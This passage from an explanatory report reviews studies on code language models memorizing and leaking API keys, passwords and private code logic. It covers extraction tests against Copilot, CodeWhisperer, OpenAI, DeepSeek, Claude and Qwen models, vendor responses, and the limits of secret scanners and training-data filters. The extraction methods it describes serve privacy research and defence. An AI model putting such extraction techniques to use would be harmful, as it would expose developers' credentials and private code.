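The model output keys and passwords, the most dangerous types, least often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how hard each type is to learn. After each training pass, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct string, then averaged it over training. The average was below 0.1 for at least 66% of the keys. Keys and passwords are often random, so they have few patterns for the model to learn, whereas IP addresses have a regular structure.

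The paper presents IP addresses as the clearest example of data that leaks because it is easy to learn, but the totals support this only weakly. Nearly half of the leaked IP addresses came from one model, and usernames leaked more often overall even though many were hard for the models to learn. The paper also claims to show that ease of learning causes leakage, but its causal results are identical for two pairs of different models. This looks like a copying error, so the simple counts are better evidence.

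The models learned some keys easily, giving about 13% of the IP addresses and keys average probabilities between 0.8 and 1. One possible reason is that developers had copied these keys into many public files, and the models had trained on some of them before the experiment. The leak counts therefore reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning, and they don't show how often a model would leak a new key after fine-tuning alone.

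Larger Qwen models reproduced more keys, from 16 for the model with 3 billion parameters to 40 for the one with 14 billion. But a 3-billion-parameter model outside the Qwen family reproduced 74, more than any larger model in the study, so size is a poor guide to how many keys models from different developers will reproduce.

Nie and colleagues found that models tended to output short keys with simple formats more often than long, complex ones. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) similarly reports that, for code in general, models are most likely to memorize frequent and simple snippets.

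*PrivCode* found that passwords were among the types models memorized more readily, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. But *PrivCode* used made-up passwords repeated a set number of times, whereas Yang and colleagues used passwords they found in real files. Which types models memorize most readily may therefore depend on the examples researchers choose.

### Code that comes back in different words

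A key is useful only if every character is right, so comparing a model's output with the original text is a good way to test for memorized keys. This method works less well for private code. A company may care most about what its program does, such as how it sets prices, and a model could reproduce that with different variable names and a different structure.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a study led by Meta, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested for this, which they call functional memorization. They took functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from the training data of four open models and used another model to pick out those with meaningful logic, such as business rules. The model being tested received a function's opening line and some of the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function.

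A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the two as equivalent if they behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs. To rule out lucky or obvious answers, they gave the same task to a reference model, usually an earlier version that hadn't yet trained on that part of the data. A function counted as functionally memorized only if the reference model failed and the text of the tested model's version differed enough from the original.

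In one example, the original function contained specific values for certain cities. OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, generated a function with a different structure but the same values, and its results matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's function did not match the original's results on any of the inputs.

The models reproduced 0.3–3.4% of the selected functions this way, depending on the model and programming language. For OLMo-3-32B, the text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test found. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 67% didn't behave like the original. They often shared standard phrases or comments with it, but not the logic.

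Larger models memorized more here too, with rates 20–70% higher for OLMo-3-32B than for the 7-billion-parameter version. Repetition also mattered, but mainly repetition of meaning rather than text. Functions that the models reproduced with the same behaviour but different text had, on average, 83 other functions with similar meaning in the training data, but fewer than one near-copy. Functions that the models didn't reproduce had an average of 14 with similar meaning. Deduplication based only on similar text would leave most of these related functions in place.

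The reference models weren't a perfect comparison. The later versions had also trained on data other than the test functions, so some may have succeeded because they had become better at programming. This is less likely when a function contains arbitrary details, such as the values for particular cities, than when many programmers would write it the same way.

The functions also came from public datasets, where several people may have published similar logic. A company's private pricing rules might appear in only one codebase, which would make them harder for a model to memorize. But if the company keeps many versions of those rules in its commit history, or its developers ask a coding assistant about them every day, the training data could contain many variations of the same logic. Nobody has yet measured functional memorization of code from private sessions.

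## Have real secrets been recovered from deployed models?

Researchers have recovered real secrets from deployed models, though in small numbers. They have gotten GitHub Copilot, Amazon's CodeWhisperer and models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek to output strings that match keys in public code. In these studies, the only keys from commercial tools that researchers tested and found to work were two sample keys from a payment company's documentation.

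### The first reports

In 2021, an engineer at the email company SendGrid reported that GitHub Copilot, released that year, had suggested working API keys. According to Analytics Drift, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, replied that "these secrets are almost entirely fictional, synthesized from the training data", which doesn't rule out that a few were real.

*GitHub Copilot and API Keys* describes another user who said Copilot had produced a link to an Airbnb test server with a working key. The link failed when the user changed the key, which suggests that the server was checking it. The user guessed that Airbnb had leaked the key, that GitHub had trained Copilot on private code, or that the key was meant to be public, but one user's report isn't enough to tell which was right.

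### How researchers tell a memorized key from an invented one

A model trained on thousands of payment keys can write a new string that has the right prefix, length and mix of characters but doesn't work as a key. Researchers call any string that looks like a key "plausible" and then try to find out which ones are real.

The usual way to check a key that a model outputs is to search public code for the exact string. Chance matches are very unlikely, so a match is good evidence that the key was in the training data. But the key may be a sample that was never secret and that developers copied from documentation. Developers also publish code that AI tools wrote, so if a model keeps generating the same made-up key, that key could later appear in public code.

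The search also misses real keys. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, point out that GitHub's code search covers only the current version of a repository's default branch. The search wouldn't find the key Ana deleted, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model invented the string.

Researchers can also test the key by sending it to its service. But this means using somebody's credential without permission, so some researchers don't do it, and Huang and colleagues tried only keys for test systems. A key that the service rejects may be invented or expired.

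A third kind of evidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to each token, when these are visible. Nie and colleagues compared 311 real secrets with 311 invented ones from the same model. In real secrets, the model usually gave low probabilities to the first few tokens and high ones to the rest, probably because many keys share the same opening, but after a few more characters only one memorized key still fits. In invented secrets, the probabilities stayed uneven, and some strings repeated the same characters. Outsiders can't use this check on the many commercial tools that show only the finished text.

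### Copilot and other coding assistants

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, tested Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot, for leaks of personal data as well as secrets. They confirmed each leak by finding it on GitHub and reading the matching code. They found 43 leaks in 2,560 outputs, or 1.7%. The paper's headline figure of 8% is the number of leaks divided by the number of prompts, each of which produced five outputs.

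Only four of the 43 leaks were in the paper's "secret" category: two passwords, one private key and one item of biometric data. One password shown in the paper appears to be a hash, a scrambled version that a website stores and which can't be used directly to log in. Niu and colleagues think they found few secrets because GitHub warns users about secrets in their repositories.

In 30 of the leaks, the information belonged to someone other than the person named in the prompt, often someone mentioned in the same file. A prompt about one person can therefore expose another person's data.

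Huang and colleagues looked only for credentials. In 2023 and early 2024 they tested two commercial coding assistants, two open models and two chatbots on 18 types of key. The table shows how many plausible strings each tool produced and how many of those the researchers found in public code.

| Tool | Plausible strings | Found in public code | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% |
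| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% |
| Code Llama (13B) | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Stable Code (3B) | 52 | 11 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 444 | 8 | 2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 94 | 4 | 4% |

Nie and colleagues summarise the study by writing that Copilot generated 2,702 hard-coded credentials, but only 200 of those strings had a match. Copilot also offered up to ten suggestions at a time, while CodeWhisperer offered one. Matched keys made up about 2.5% of all suggestions for both tools, so the study gives no reason to think that Copilot leaked more readily.

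The test used public files from which the researchers had removed the keys. In 103 of Copilot's 200 matches, the tool restored the key that had been removed, which anyone with the original file already had. The other 97 are more worrying because Copilot produced a key that was not in the original file but appeared elsewhere in public code.

Huang and colleagues tried only three types of key, all used to test payments without moving real money. Two keys worked, and one of them had come from five of the six tools. Both were sample keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payment company. The tools can therefore reproduce a key exactly, but Stripe had published these two on purpose, and sample keys appear in many projects.

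Copilot's optional filter, which hides suggestions matching public code, reduced the number of plausible strings from 2,702 to 1,396. Huang and colleagues say the number of memorized keys fell only slightly, but their percentages imply a drop from 200 to about 70. The similar filter in CodeWhisperer made almost no difference.

### Open code models

Nie and colleagues report a much larger number, 1,076 real secrets from five code models that anyone can download. The totals ranged from 95 for StableCode-3B to 358 for CodeLlama-13B, with 1,200 attempts per model. They counted a secret as real if its service accepted it. When they couldn't test a secret that way, they counted it if they found it on GitHub and it wasn't a usage example.

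This is strong evidence that code models memorize credentials, but it doesn't mean that 1,076 different people's secrets leaked. The total adds up the results for five models, so a key that came out of two models counts twice. The most common type was Stripe's test key. Huang and colleagues found that Stripe's own sample keys work, so they would pass the first check. Some of the 1,076 may therefore be samples.

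A second experiment covered eight more types of key, with 100 attempts per type for each model. It produced 81 real keys in 4,000 attempts. Of these, 47 were Stripe live keys, which handle real payments, and 23 were Google client secrets, which identify an app to Google. Only 11 were Amazon cloud keys, although these were the most common of the eight types on GitHub. Nie and colleagues think the models had mostly memorized widely shared sample keys instead of real ones. The main method recovered no real keys for the other five types.

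The count also leaves out keys that had expired and disappeared from GitHub before the test. This matters most for older models, because owners have had longer to remove the keys those models trained on.

### Newer commercial models

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1). They searched GitHub for each plausible string, and two of them then read the matching code to exclude test data and made-up examples.

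Out of 400 test cases for secret keys, researchers confirmed an average of eight leaks (2%) per OpenAI model and six (1.5%) per DeepSeek model. The models produced many more plausible keys that the researchers couldn't confirm. The OpenAI models averaged 181 plausible keys each, and the DeepSeek models about 300.

These rates come from tests designed to draw out private data, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see somebody's key. The DeepSeek rate is also uncertain because the paper lists 484 accepted requests for secret keys out of 400.

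The study confirmed about 106 leaks per OpenAI model and 80 per DeepSeek model, including leaks of personal data. The evidence for some of the personal data is weaker than for keys, because a model can easily generate a date of birth that matches one in public code by chance.

### Keys that researchers trained into models

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two different tests in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*. In the first, they deliberately trained three open models on keys and counted how many they could recover from the models' output. They used 100 keys for each of five services and put each key in a short piece of code. They had generated the keys themselves and kept them private, so they knew which recovered keys were correct.

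The table shows how many of the 100 keys they recovered for each service, using their best method.

| Fine-tuned model | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI | OpenRouter | Stripe (test) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 57 | 62 | 6 | 45 | 5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45 | 56 | 13 | 41 | 20 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 | 65 | 17 | 51 | 60 | 49.4 |

Simpler methods had already recovered averages of 28 to 44 keys, which means much of the result comes from how thoroughly the models had memorized the keys. Recovery also varied by key type. OpenAI keys were hard to recover from all three models, perhaps because they are longer and a single wrong character makes a key useless. The number of Stripe keys recovered ranged from 5 to 60, depending on the model.

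These figures come from models that the researchers fine-tuned on a small set of examples, each containing a key. A key like Ana's would make up a far smaller share of pretraining data, so the figures don't estimate how often ordinary training stores a key. The test is more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on a small collection of its own code without removing the keys.

Most of the plausible keys these models produced were not real, even though the models had certainly trained on real keys. In the tests where Zhao and colleagues measured this, the share that were real ranged from about 2% for OpenAI keys to 24% for Google keys.

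### Six keys from deployed systems

In the second test, Zhao and colleagues tested deployed models they had not helped train. Qwen3-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key. OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The researchers found all six keys on public GitHub.

This is the most recent evidence that deployed models can output keys from public code. The paper presents the six keys as "representative" examples, but doesn't report how many attempts it took to get them or how many other strings had no match. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a leak rate or tell which of the three models leaks most.

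For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try the keys, so nobody knows whether they worked. Even those that matched keys on GitHub could be expired, or could be dummy keys that developers had copied from a tutorial.

The systems may also have looked the keys up instead of memorizing them. The paper's abstract describes the systems as "spanning OpenAI and Claude Code", and coding agents such as Claude Code can search the web.

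Zhao and colleagues conclude that memorized secrets are an "operational security risk". The six keys support a narrower claim, that such output is possible.

### Has a secret come out of private data?

None of these studies recovered a secret from a deployed model and traced it to private data alone. Zhao and colleagues mention the ZCode uploads as a way for private credentials to enter training data, but all six of their matches were in public code. The keys are therefore evidence about secrets that enter training data through public code, and they don't show that any company trained on private workspaces.

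These studies would have trouble detecting a private secret even if a model produced one, because they confirm most keys by searching public code. If Ana's key existed only in her private repository and a model output it, the search would find nothing, and the researchers would probably assume the model had made the key up. Testing the key with the service it belongs to could show that it worked, but not where the model had learned it. The lack of a confirmed case in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that private secrets don't leak.

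Niu and colleagues argue that a model that leaks public code would probably also leak private code if it were trained on it. They note that GitHub's telemetry policy allowed training on users' private code, but they had no private data to test their argument. The controlled test by Zhao and colleagues supports part of it, because the models reproduced many of the privately held keys, which they had learned only through fine-tuning. But the test doesn't show that a company has trained a deployed model on private keys, or that such a model would memorize them among much more data.

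The owner of a private repository could get better evidence by planting a canary, a unique made-up string, in the code. If a model later produced the canary without access to the repository, the string must have entered the model's training data from the private code, unless it had leaked somewhere else first.

### What the vendors replied

Niu and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI. GitHub acknowledged that users sometimes upload private or copyrighted material and pointed to its process for requesting removal, but didn't address the leaks from the model. OpenAI had not replied when the paper came out.

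In July 2023, shortly before that paper came out, GitHub (2023) said that Copilot's suggestions "are not copied and pasted from any code database". It said that the model predicts what is likely to come next and that Copilot uses security measures to remove sensitive information. The description of how the model works is accurate, but it doesn't rule out leaks, because a model can also predict a key it has memorized.

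Huang and colleagues decided they didn't need to notify the vendors, because the two working keys were public samples. That reason doesn't apply to the other keys they matched on GitHub, most of which they hadn't tried. Some of those may have belonged to people who would have wanted a warning.

Zhao and colleagues say that they disclosed their examples responsibly, but they record no reply from Alibaba, OpenAI or Anthropic.

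### Why searching public code may be easier

Someone who wants a working key usually has little reason to get it from a model. Most of the plausible keys that models produce are wrong, and picking out the real ones takes further work. A key in a public repository comes with the code that uses it, which often shows what the key gives access to and who owns it. The raw Stack v3 alone contained more than half a million working secrets, compared with six untested keys in the study of deployed systems.

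KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, publicised the 2025 leak of an xAI key in an employee's GitHub repository. The key gave access to models that appeared to be made for working with internal data from Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian constantly scans GitHub for exposed keys and automatically alerts the people affected.

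Niu and colleagues, however, found personal information for only nine of their 43 leaks when they searched GitHub for the text of the prompts behind them. They may have missed some, because some searches returned thousands of results and they read only the top ones. Most of the leaks were also personal details, which have no standard form. Many API keys do have one, so software can find them without using the surrounding text.

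A model could still be useful to an attacker if the key has disappeared from public code since training. Even then, the attacker might find the key more easily in a fork, an archive or an old dataset, where the exact text survives and there is no risk that a model made it up.

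## How well do scanners and filters remove secrets before training?

Filters remove many secrets from training data, but none of the tools in the tests below found them all. A filter's recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its precision is the share of the strings it flags that are real secrets. If a file contains ten secrets and a filter flags eight strings, six of them real, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The four secrets it missed stay in the data, and removing the two strings it flagged by mistake damages harmless code.

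### Fixed patterns

The simplest method is to search for strings that match the format of a known type of key. Programmers write each format as a regular expression, a rule such as "these four characters, then 32 letters or digits". The search is fast, and it rarely produces false positives when the format has a long, distinctive prefix.

Looser rules raise many false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) describes SecretBench, a benchmark built by running 761 regular expressions over 818 public repositories. The search produced 97,479 candidates, but people who checked them by hand found that only 15,084 (15%) were real secrets.

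Patterns also miss any format that nobody has written a rule for. GitGuardian has found more than 1,270 providers that issue keys, and it added 105 detectors in 2025. Passwords have no standard format. Patterns can even miss a key in a known format if a developer splits it across two lines of code or stores it in an encoding such as Base64, which changes the opening characters that the pattern matches.

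### Measures of randomness

Many scanners also look for strings that seem random, whatever their format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up by its i-th distinct character, and H is in bits per character. In the word "password", the s makes up 2/8 of the string and the other six letters 1/8 each, so H = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75. The invented string "q7Rk2xVb9LmT4wZp" has 16 different characters, each making up 1/16 of it, so its entropy is log₂ 16 = 4. A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 would flag the invented string but not the word.

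Part of that difference comes from length. A string of n characters can't score above log₂ n, so a threshold of 3.5 misses every password shorter than 12 characters, however random it is. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so "abcdefghijklmnop" scores 4 as well.

Entropy checks therefore miss short passwords and many passwords made of words. They also flag harmless strings such as hashes, which programs calculate from files to identify them. So scanners usually combine entropy checks with patterns, or look for a word like "token" nearby.

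### Checking with the issuing service

A scanner can also test a string by sending it to the service it seems to belong to. If the service accepts the string, it is almost certainly a real secret. Truffle Security used this kind of check to count live secrets in public datasets.

Automatic validation can't confirm a password for a company's internal database, because outsiders can't reach the database, and there may be no service to test a private encryption key against. GitGuardian reports 1.3 million secrets that nobody can currently validate automatically. It rates 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk.

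GitGuardian also says that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they prioritize only those that a service has confirmed. The figure comes from unresolved leaks at its business customers, and "critical" means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on the company's own risk scale. GitGuardian sells a product that ranks the unconfirmed leaks, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also describes what a security team would neglect rather than what a dataset filter would leave in, but a filter that removed only confirmed secrets would similarly leave in any it couldn't test.

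### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether a string is a secret. It can use the surrounding code, so it can recognise a password made of ordinary words if it is stored in a variable called "db_password". It can also learn to ignore placeholders such as "your-key-here".

Rahman and colleagues tested whether language models could tell real secrets from harmless strings. They gave each model a candidate string from SecretBench with about 200 characters of the surrounding code. The test set contained 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, reached 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, did little better than guessing before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 24,000 labelled strings, it missed 37 of the secrets and wrongly flagged four harmless strings.

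The paper reports 98.6% precision and 98.5% recall for the fine-tuned model. These figures seem to be averages over secrets and harmless strings. For secrets alone, the counts give 99.7% precision and 97.5% recall.

However, the model judged only strings that the 761 patterns had already caught. Any secret the patterns missed never entered the test, so the recall of the whole system is unknown and must be lower than the model's. The benchmark is also weak evidence about passwords, which make up 150 of its 15,084 secrets. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the model rejected a hardcoded login with the password "password" because real secrets are usually more random, but some people do use passwords like that.

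The model is also slow, taking 0.19 seconds per string on a high-end gaming graphics card. At that rate, one card would need about seven months to check 100 million strings, so it makes sense to narrow down the candidates with patterns first.

Smaller models can scan an entire training dataset. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels personal data in text. It is small enough to run on a laptop, and it labels all the tokens of a text in a single pass. According to the announcement, *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter*, one of the model's eight categories covers passwords and API keys. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work, but the announcement doesn't say whether that includes cleaning training data.

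How well Privacy Filter detects secrets depends heavily on context. OpenAI (2026) tested it on short invented sentences. Recall for secrets was 71% when a clue such as "this is my access token" came before the secret, 42% when the clue came after it, and 36% when there was no clue. In the model card, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss new credential formats, project-specific tokens, and secrets split up by the surrounding code. It can also flag hashes, placeholders and sample keys as secrets.

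*Surprise Masking* (2026) describes a method that works more like an entropy check but takes context into account. It uses a language model's predictions to find private strings. A model can predict most ordinary code fairly well, so a random key stands out as unlikely, whatever its format. The method then masks the unlikely text, sometimes along with harmless code next to it. It may miss a key that has been copied into thousands of public files if the model has already memorized that key.

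### What the benchmarks show

CredData, a benchmark from Samsung, contains 4,583 real credentials in 11,408 files from public repositories. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) lists several scanners' scores on it. For *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), Gorijala tested nine scanners on the scripts that browsers download with a single organisation's web pages. Common Crawl's raw archive contains a lot of such scripts. Gorijala collected the 194 secrets in this second benchmark with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and manual review.

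| Tool | Test material | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CredSweeper | CredData | 91.6% | 80.7% | Biringa and Kul |
| Gitleaks | CredData | 52.5% | 24.4% | Biringa and Kul |
| Detect Secrets | CredData | 14.1% | 38.1% | Biringa and Kul |
| Privacy Filter | CredData, scored by token | 74.7% | 96.5% | OpenAI |
| SecretSifter | One organisation's web code | 86.3% | 77.8% | Gorijala |
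| TruffleHog | One organisation's web code | 89.9% | 36.6% | Gorijala |
| SecretFinder | One organisation's web code | 4.3% | 32.5% | Gorijala |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | SecretBench strings that patterns had caught | 99.7% | 97.5% | Calculated from counts in Rahman and colleagues |

The best scores on the first two benchmarks warrant some caution because Samsung made both CredSweeper and CredData, and Gorijala developed SecretSifter. OpenAI scored Privacy Filter by token, not by secret. Private encryption keys run to many lines, while passwords are only a few characters long, so a filter can score well by finding the keys even if it misses many passwords. Biringa and Kul report nearly perfect scores for their own model, but it appears to sort known credentials into eight types, which is easier than finding them among ordinary code.

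Gorijala's figures for SecretSifter are also inconsistent. The results by type of secret total 189, but the overall count is 151. Gorijala attributes the difference to secrets that belong to more than one type, but the type sizes add up to exactly 194, which leaves no room for overlap. The counts for TruffleHog are consistent.

A scanner's results also depend on its rules. Gorijala gave TruffleHog and three other tools six extra rules for the kinds of key common in the organisation's code. This raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 secrets. The 36.6% in the table includes the extra rules, so TruffleHog would have found far fewer secrets in the same code with its default settings.

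All nine scanners missed the same 27 of the 194 secrets. TruffleHog and the other tools that search the raw text missed all 37 settings that developers had encrypted and all three plain passwords. SecretFinder also raised 1,402 false alarms, many triggered by identifiers that software had generated while preparing the pages.

### Why rare secrets are hard to filter

All the ordinary scanners in Biringa and Kul's comparison had an accuracy of 99.9%, but one of them, Truffle Hog3, found less than 1% of the credentials. Accuracy counts every correct decision, and nearly all code contains no credentials, so a scanner that flags almost nothing still scores high.

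As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of the 100 million files in a dataset contain a secret, and that a filter finds 90% of those files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter would miss 50,000 files with secrets and wrongly flag 995,000 clean files.

| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a secret | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Clean files | 995,000 | 98,505,000 | 99,500,000 |
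| All files | 1,445,000 | 98,555,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter leaves 50,000 files with secrets in the dataset, and only about 31% of the files it flags contain secrets. Cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 82%, but the 50,000 files would remain. A second filter with 90% recall would reduce them to 5,000 if its misses were independent of the first filter's. In practice, two filters tend to miss the same secrets, such as passwords made of words.

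Scanners made for security teams favour precision because the team has to investigate each alarm. GitGuardian, for example, deliberately drops some borderline cases to keep false alarms down. A dataset maker can tolerate more false alarms, because nobody has to read them and losing 1% of the files does little harm. A security scanner's default settings may therefore miss too many secrets when used to clean training data.

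Real searches have similar problems with precision. In *WildCode Revisited*, only 53% of the conversations that the filters flagged contained a real secret. In 84 of them, the user had supplied the key, but there were only 34 different keys because some users had sent the same prompt several times. A filter that missed one key could therefore leave several copies of it in the data.

### How BigCode cleaned the StarCoder data

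BigCode's work in 2023 is still the best-documented cleaning of a code dataset. Its first attempt, described in *SantaCoder* (2023), used existing detection tools and extra filters. On a test set with only 34 keys, this method found slightly more than half of the keys, and almost 80% of the strings it flagged were real keys. When the team loosened the filters, they found more keys but also got more false alarms.

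For its next model the team trained a detector of its own, in steps that *StarCoder* (2023) sets out:

1. BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal data and secrets in 12,000 short files. They marked 22,950 items, but only 308 were keys and 598 were passwords.
2. The team trained a small model on part of this data. In tests on the rest, it found 53% of the keys.
3. To get more examples, the team had two other models label another 18,000 files. It kept a suspected key or password only if a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" came shortly before it. Training on these files first raised the detector's recall for keys to 81%. Its recall for passwords was already 97% and slipped to 96%.
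4. The team ran the detector over the dataset and discarded alarms that were probably false, including keys with fewer than nine characters and keys that didn't look like gibberish.
5. It replaced each remaining key or password with a placeholder that names the type of secret.

The detector was much better than BigCode's earlier patterns, which found 49% of the keys and raised about 27 false alarms for each key they found. Before the fourth step, 62% of the strings the detector flagged as keys and 71% of those it flagged as passwords were correct. Processing the full 815 GB took 800 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 320,256 hours for training the main model.

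The 81% may be too high for ordinary code. To get enough keys, the team used existing detection tools to choose more than half of the files, so the test probably underrepresented keys that those tools can't find. The crowd workers also made mistakes. In a sample the team checked, the workers had found 91% of the keys, and 22% of the strings they had marked as keys were something else.

BigCode also filtered GitHub issues less thoroughly than code. In issues, it used the trained detector only to find names and relied on pattern matching to find keys. Issues are a likely place for secrets because people often paste error messages into them.

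The team cut JSON and YAML, two common formats for settings files, to 1 GB each so that the model would learn the formats without memorizing the data in the files. This probably kept out some keys that the detector would have missed.

The *StarCoder* paper gives the detector a score of 70% for keys on F1, which combines precision and recall. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) gives it an F1 of 90% and says it was "trained on 22,950 secrets", but most of those were names and email addresses, so the card's score overstates how well the detector handles keys.

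### What newer datasets do

Lozhkov and colleagues later applied the same detector, unchanged, to the code, pull requests and issues for StarCoder 2. It missed some secrets. Nie and colleagues confirmed 311 real ones in the output of StarCoder2-15B, although some of these may be published sample keys. The 2026 model described in *EngGPT2* also relies on the 2023 cleaning, so any key the detector missed then could still be in its training data.

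The same method has become standard. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends labelling a sample, training a detector on it, and masking whatever the detector finds in the full dataset. It adds that this is "not a complete solution", even when combined with deduplication.

*CIDR* (2026) describes a stricter process for a dataset of industrial code. Five detectors scan the current files, with Gitleaks responsible for keys and other credentials. Software replaces what they find and then scans again. In program files, the software searches and changes only comments and quoted text, so the code itself stays intact. If any known secret remains, a final check excludes the whole repository from the dataset until a person investigates.

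The final check catches failed replacements but misses any secret that the detectors don't recognise. Gitleaks found only 24% of the credentials in CredData, so a repository could pass with several passwords still in it.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) has a language model rewrite the data instead. For code, the researchers instruct the model to replace each secret or piece of personal data with an obvious fake of the same length, such as "12345" or "abcdef", and to leave everything else alone. This includes replacing secrets in comments, but not variables that only refer to a secret. The approach keeps the code looking natural, but the model can only replace secrets it recognises, and it could also change something it shouldn't.

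### Dropping a file or redacting it

After a filter flags a file, the dataset's makers can remove the whole file or only the secret. Removing the whole file is safer because the filter may have missed another secret in it. Someone who typed a payment key into a script may well have typed the database password a few lines below, and removing only the key would leave that password in place.

The amount of data lost depends on whether developers drop only the flagged files or the whole repositories that contain them. In the invented dataset above, dropping flagged files would remove 1.4% of the files. Dropping whole repositories with the same filter would remove far more. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of clean files, and its mistakes are independent, a clean repository of 100 files has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. NVIDIA discards entire repositories, but only for cloud and API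 keys meant for use on a server, which scanners can recognise fairly reliably.

Redaction keeps the rest of the code, including useful examples of how a program connects to a service. False alarms also do less damage, because each one removes only a single string. However, a filter that replaces harmless strings at random can break the code around them, and a model may learn to write placeholders in its own programs.

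Redaction also has to cover every copy of a secret, because OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments suggest that removing only some copies can strengthen memorization. A filter could leave copies behind if it catches a key in one format but misses it in another.

### Filtering before the code leaves the developer

GitHub's push protection can block secrets when a developer is about to publish code, so dataset filters don't have to remove them later. Each false alarm interrupts the developer's work, which is a reason to block only formats that are easy to recognise. Just over half of the live secrets that Truffle Security found in The Stack v3 had formats that push protection doesn't block by default.

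GitGuardian says that keys from new AI companies are much more likely to get past push protection, because someone has to add each new key format before push protection can detect it. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in public commits in 2025.

Developers can also list files that Git should leave out of every commit, usually in a file called .gitignore. Ana keeps her .env file out of her repository this way. The list has no effect on files already in the repository, and it doesn't by itself stop a coding agent from reading the listed files. Some coding tools have their own ignore lists, but the agent may still see the key if a program prints it.

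The key may also be in places the developer didn't think to list. GitGuardian analysed data that malicious software stole from 6,943 machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack. On average, each live secret was in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build output and the caches of other tools. More than half of the machines were servers that build and test software, so the average may differ for personal computers.

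A coding agent could instead replace secrets just before it sends a request. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes how this works in general services built on language models. Software assembles the prompt, finds the private values and swaps each one for a numbered placeholder. The provider and the logs receive only the placeholders. The software can restore the real values when the answer comes back.

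The paper deals with personal data, not code, but one of its techniques would suit coding tools. The company running a service often knows whose data it is handling, so it can search the data for that person's exact details. Similarly, a coding agent could read the values in Ana's .env file on her computer and search each outgoing request for them. This would catch a password made of ordinary words, which pattern matching would miss.

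Exact matching would also help with text that other scanners don't handle well. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* points out that existing detectors look for secrets written into code, not those in plain-language instructions or a program's printed output. Exact matching would still miss a new token that the agent obtained during the session, unless the tool added it to the list.

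Redaction can also hide information the model needs. If the payment service rejects Ana's key because she left off the last character, a model that receives only a placeholder can't detect the mistake. The key also has to be replaced on her computer to keep it from the provider. If the provider redacts it after receiving the request, that may still keep it out of the training data.

### Private code has no telltale pattern

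All these methods detect secrets by a distinguishing feature, such as a familiar opening, random characters, a service that accepts the secret, or a variable named "password". Private code has no such feature. The discount rule in Ana's web shop consists of ordinary comparisons and multiplications, and it would look the same in a public tutorial. It is private because she hasn't published it, and nothing in the text shows that.

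Some private files contain hints that they are private. GitGuardian found confidentiality notices and internal server names in code that companies had exposed by accident, and the CIDR process holds back a repository if an internal system's address remains in it. A filter could drop files with such hints, but most private files have none. A company could also check a dataset for its own code, but the dataset's makers can't do this unless the company gives them the code it wants to protect.

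Removing every password from a private repository would leave its business logic untouched. To keep that code out of training, a model developer has to know where each file came from and whether the owner agreed to its use.

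## What limits the harm when a secret gets past the filters?

Canceling the secret is still the most reliable protection. AI developers can also make a model less likely to memorize a key or output it, but most of these measures work better on long passages than on a short key that appears in many different files.

### Removing repeated copies

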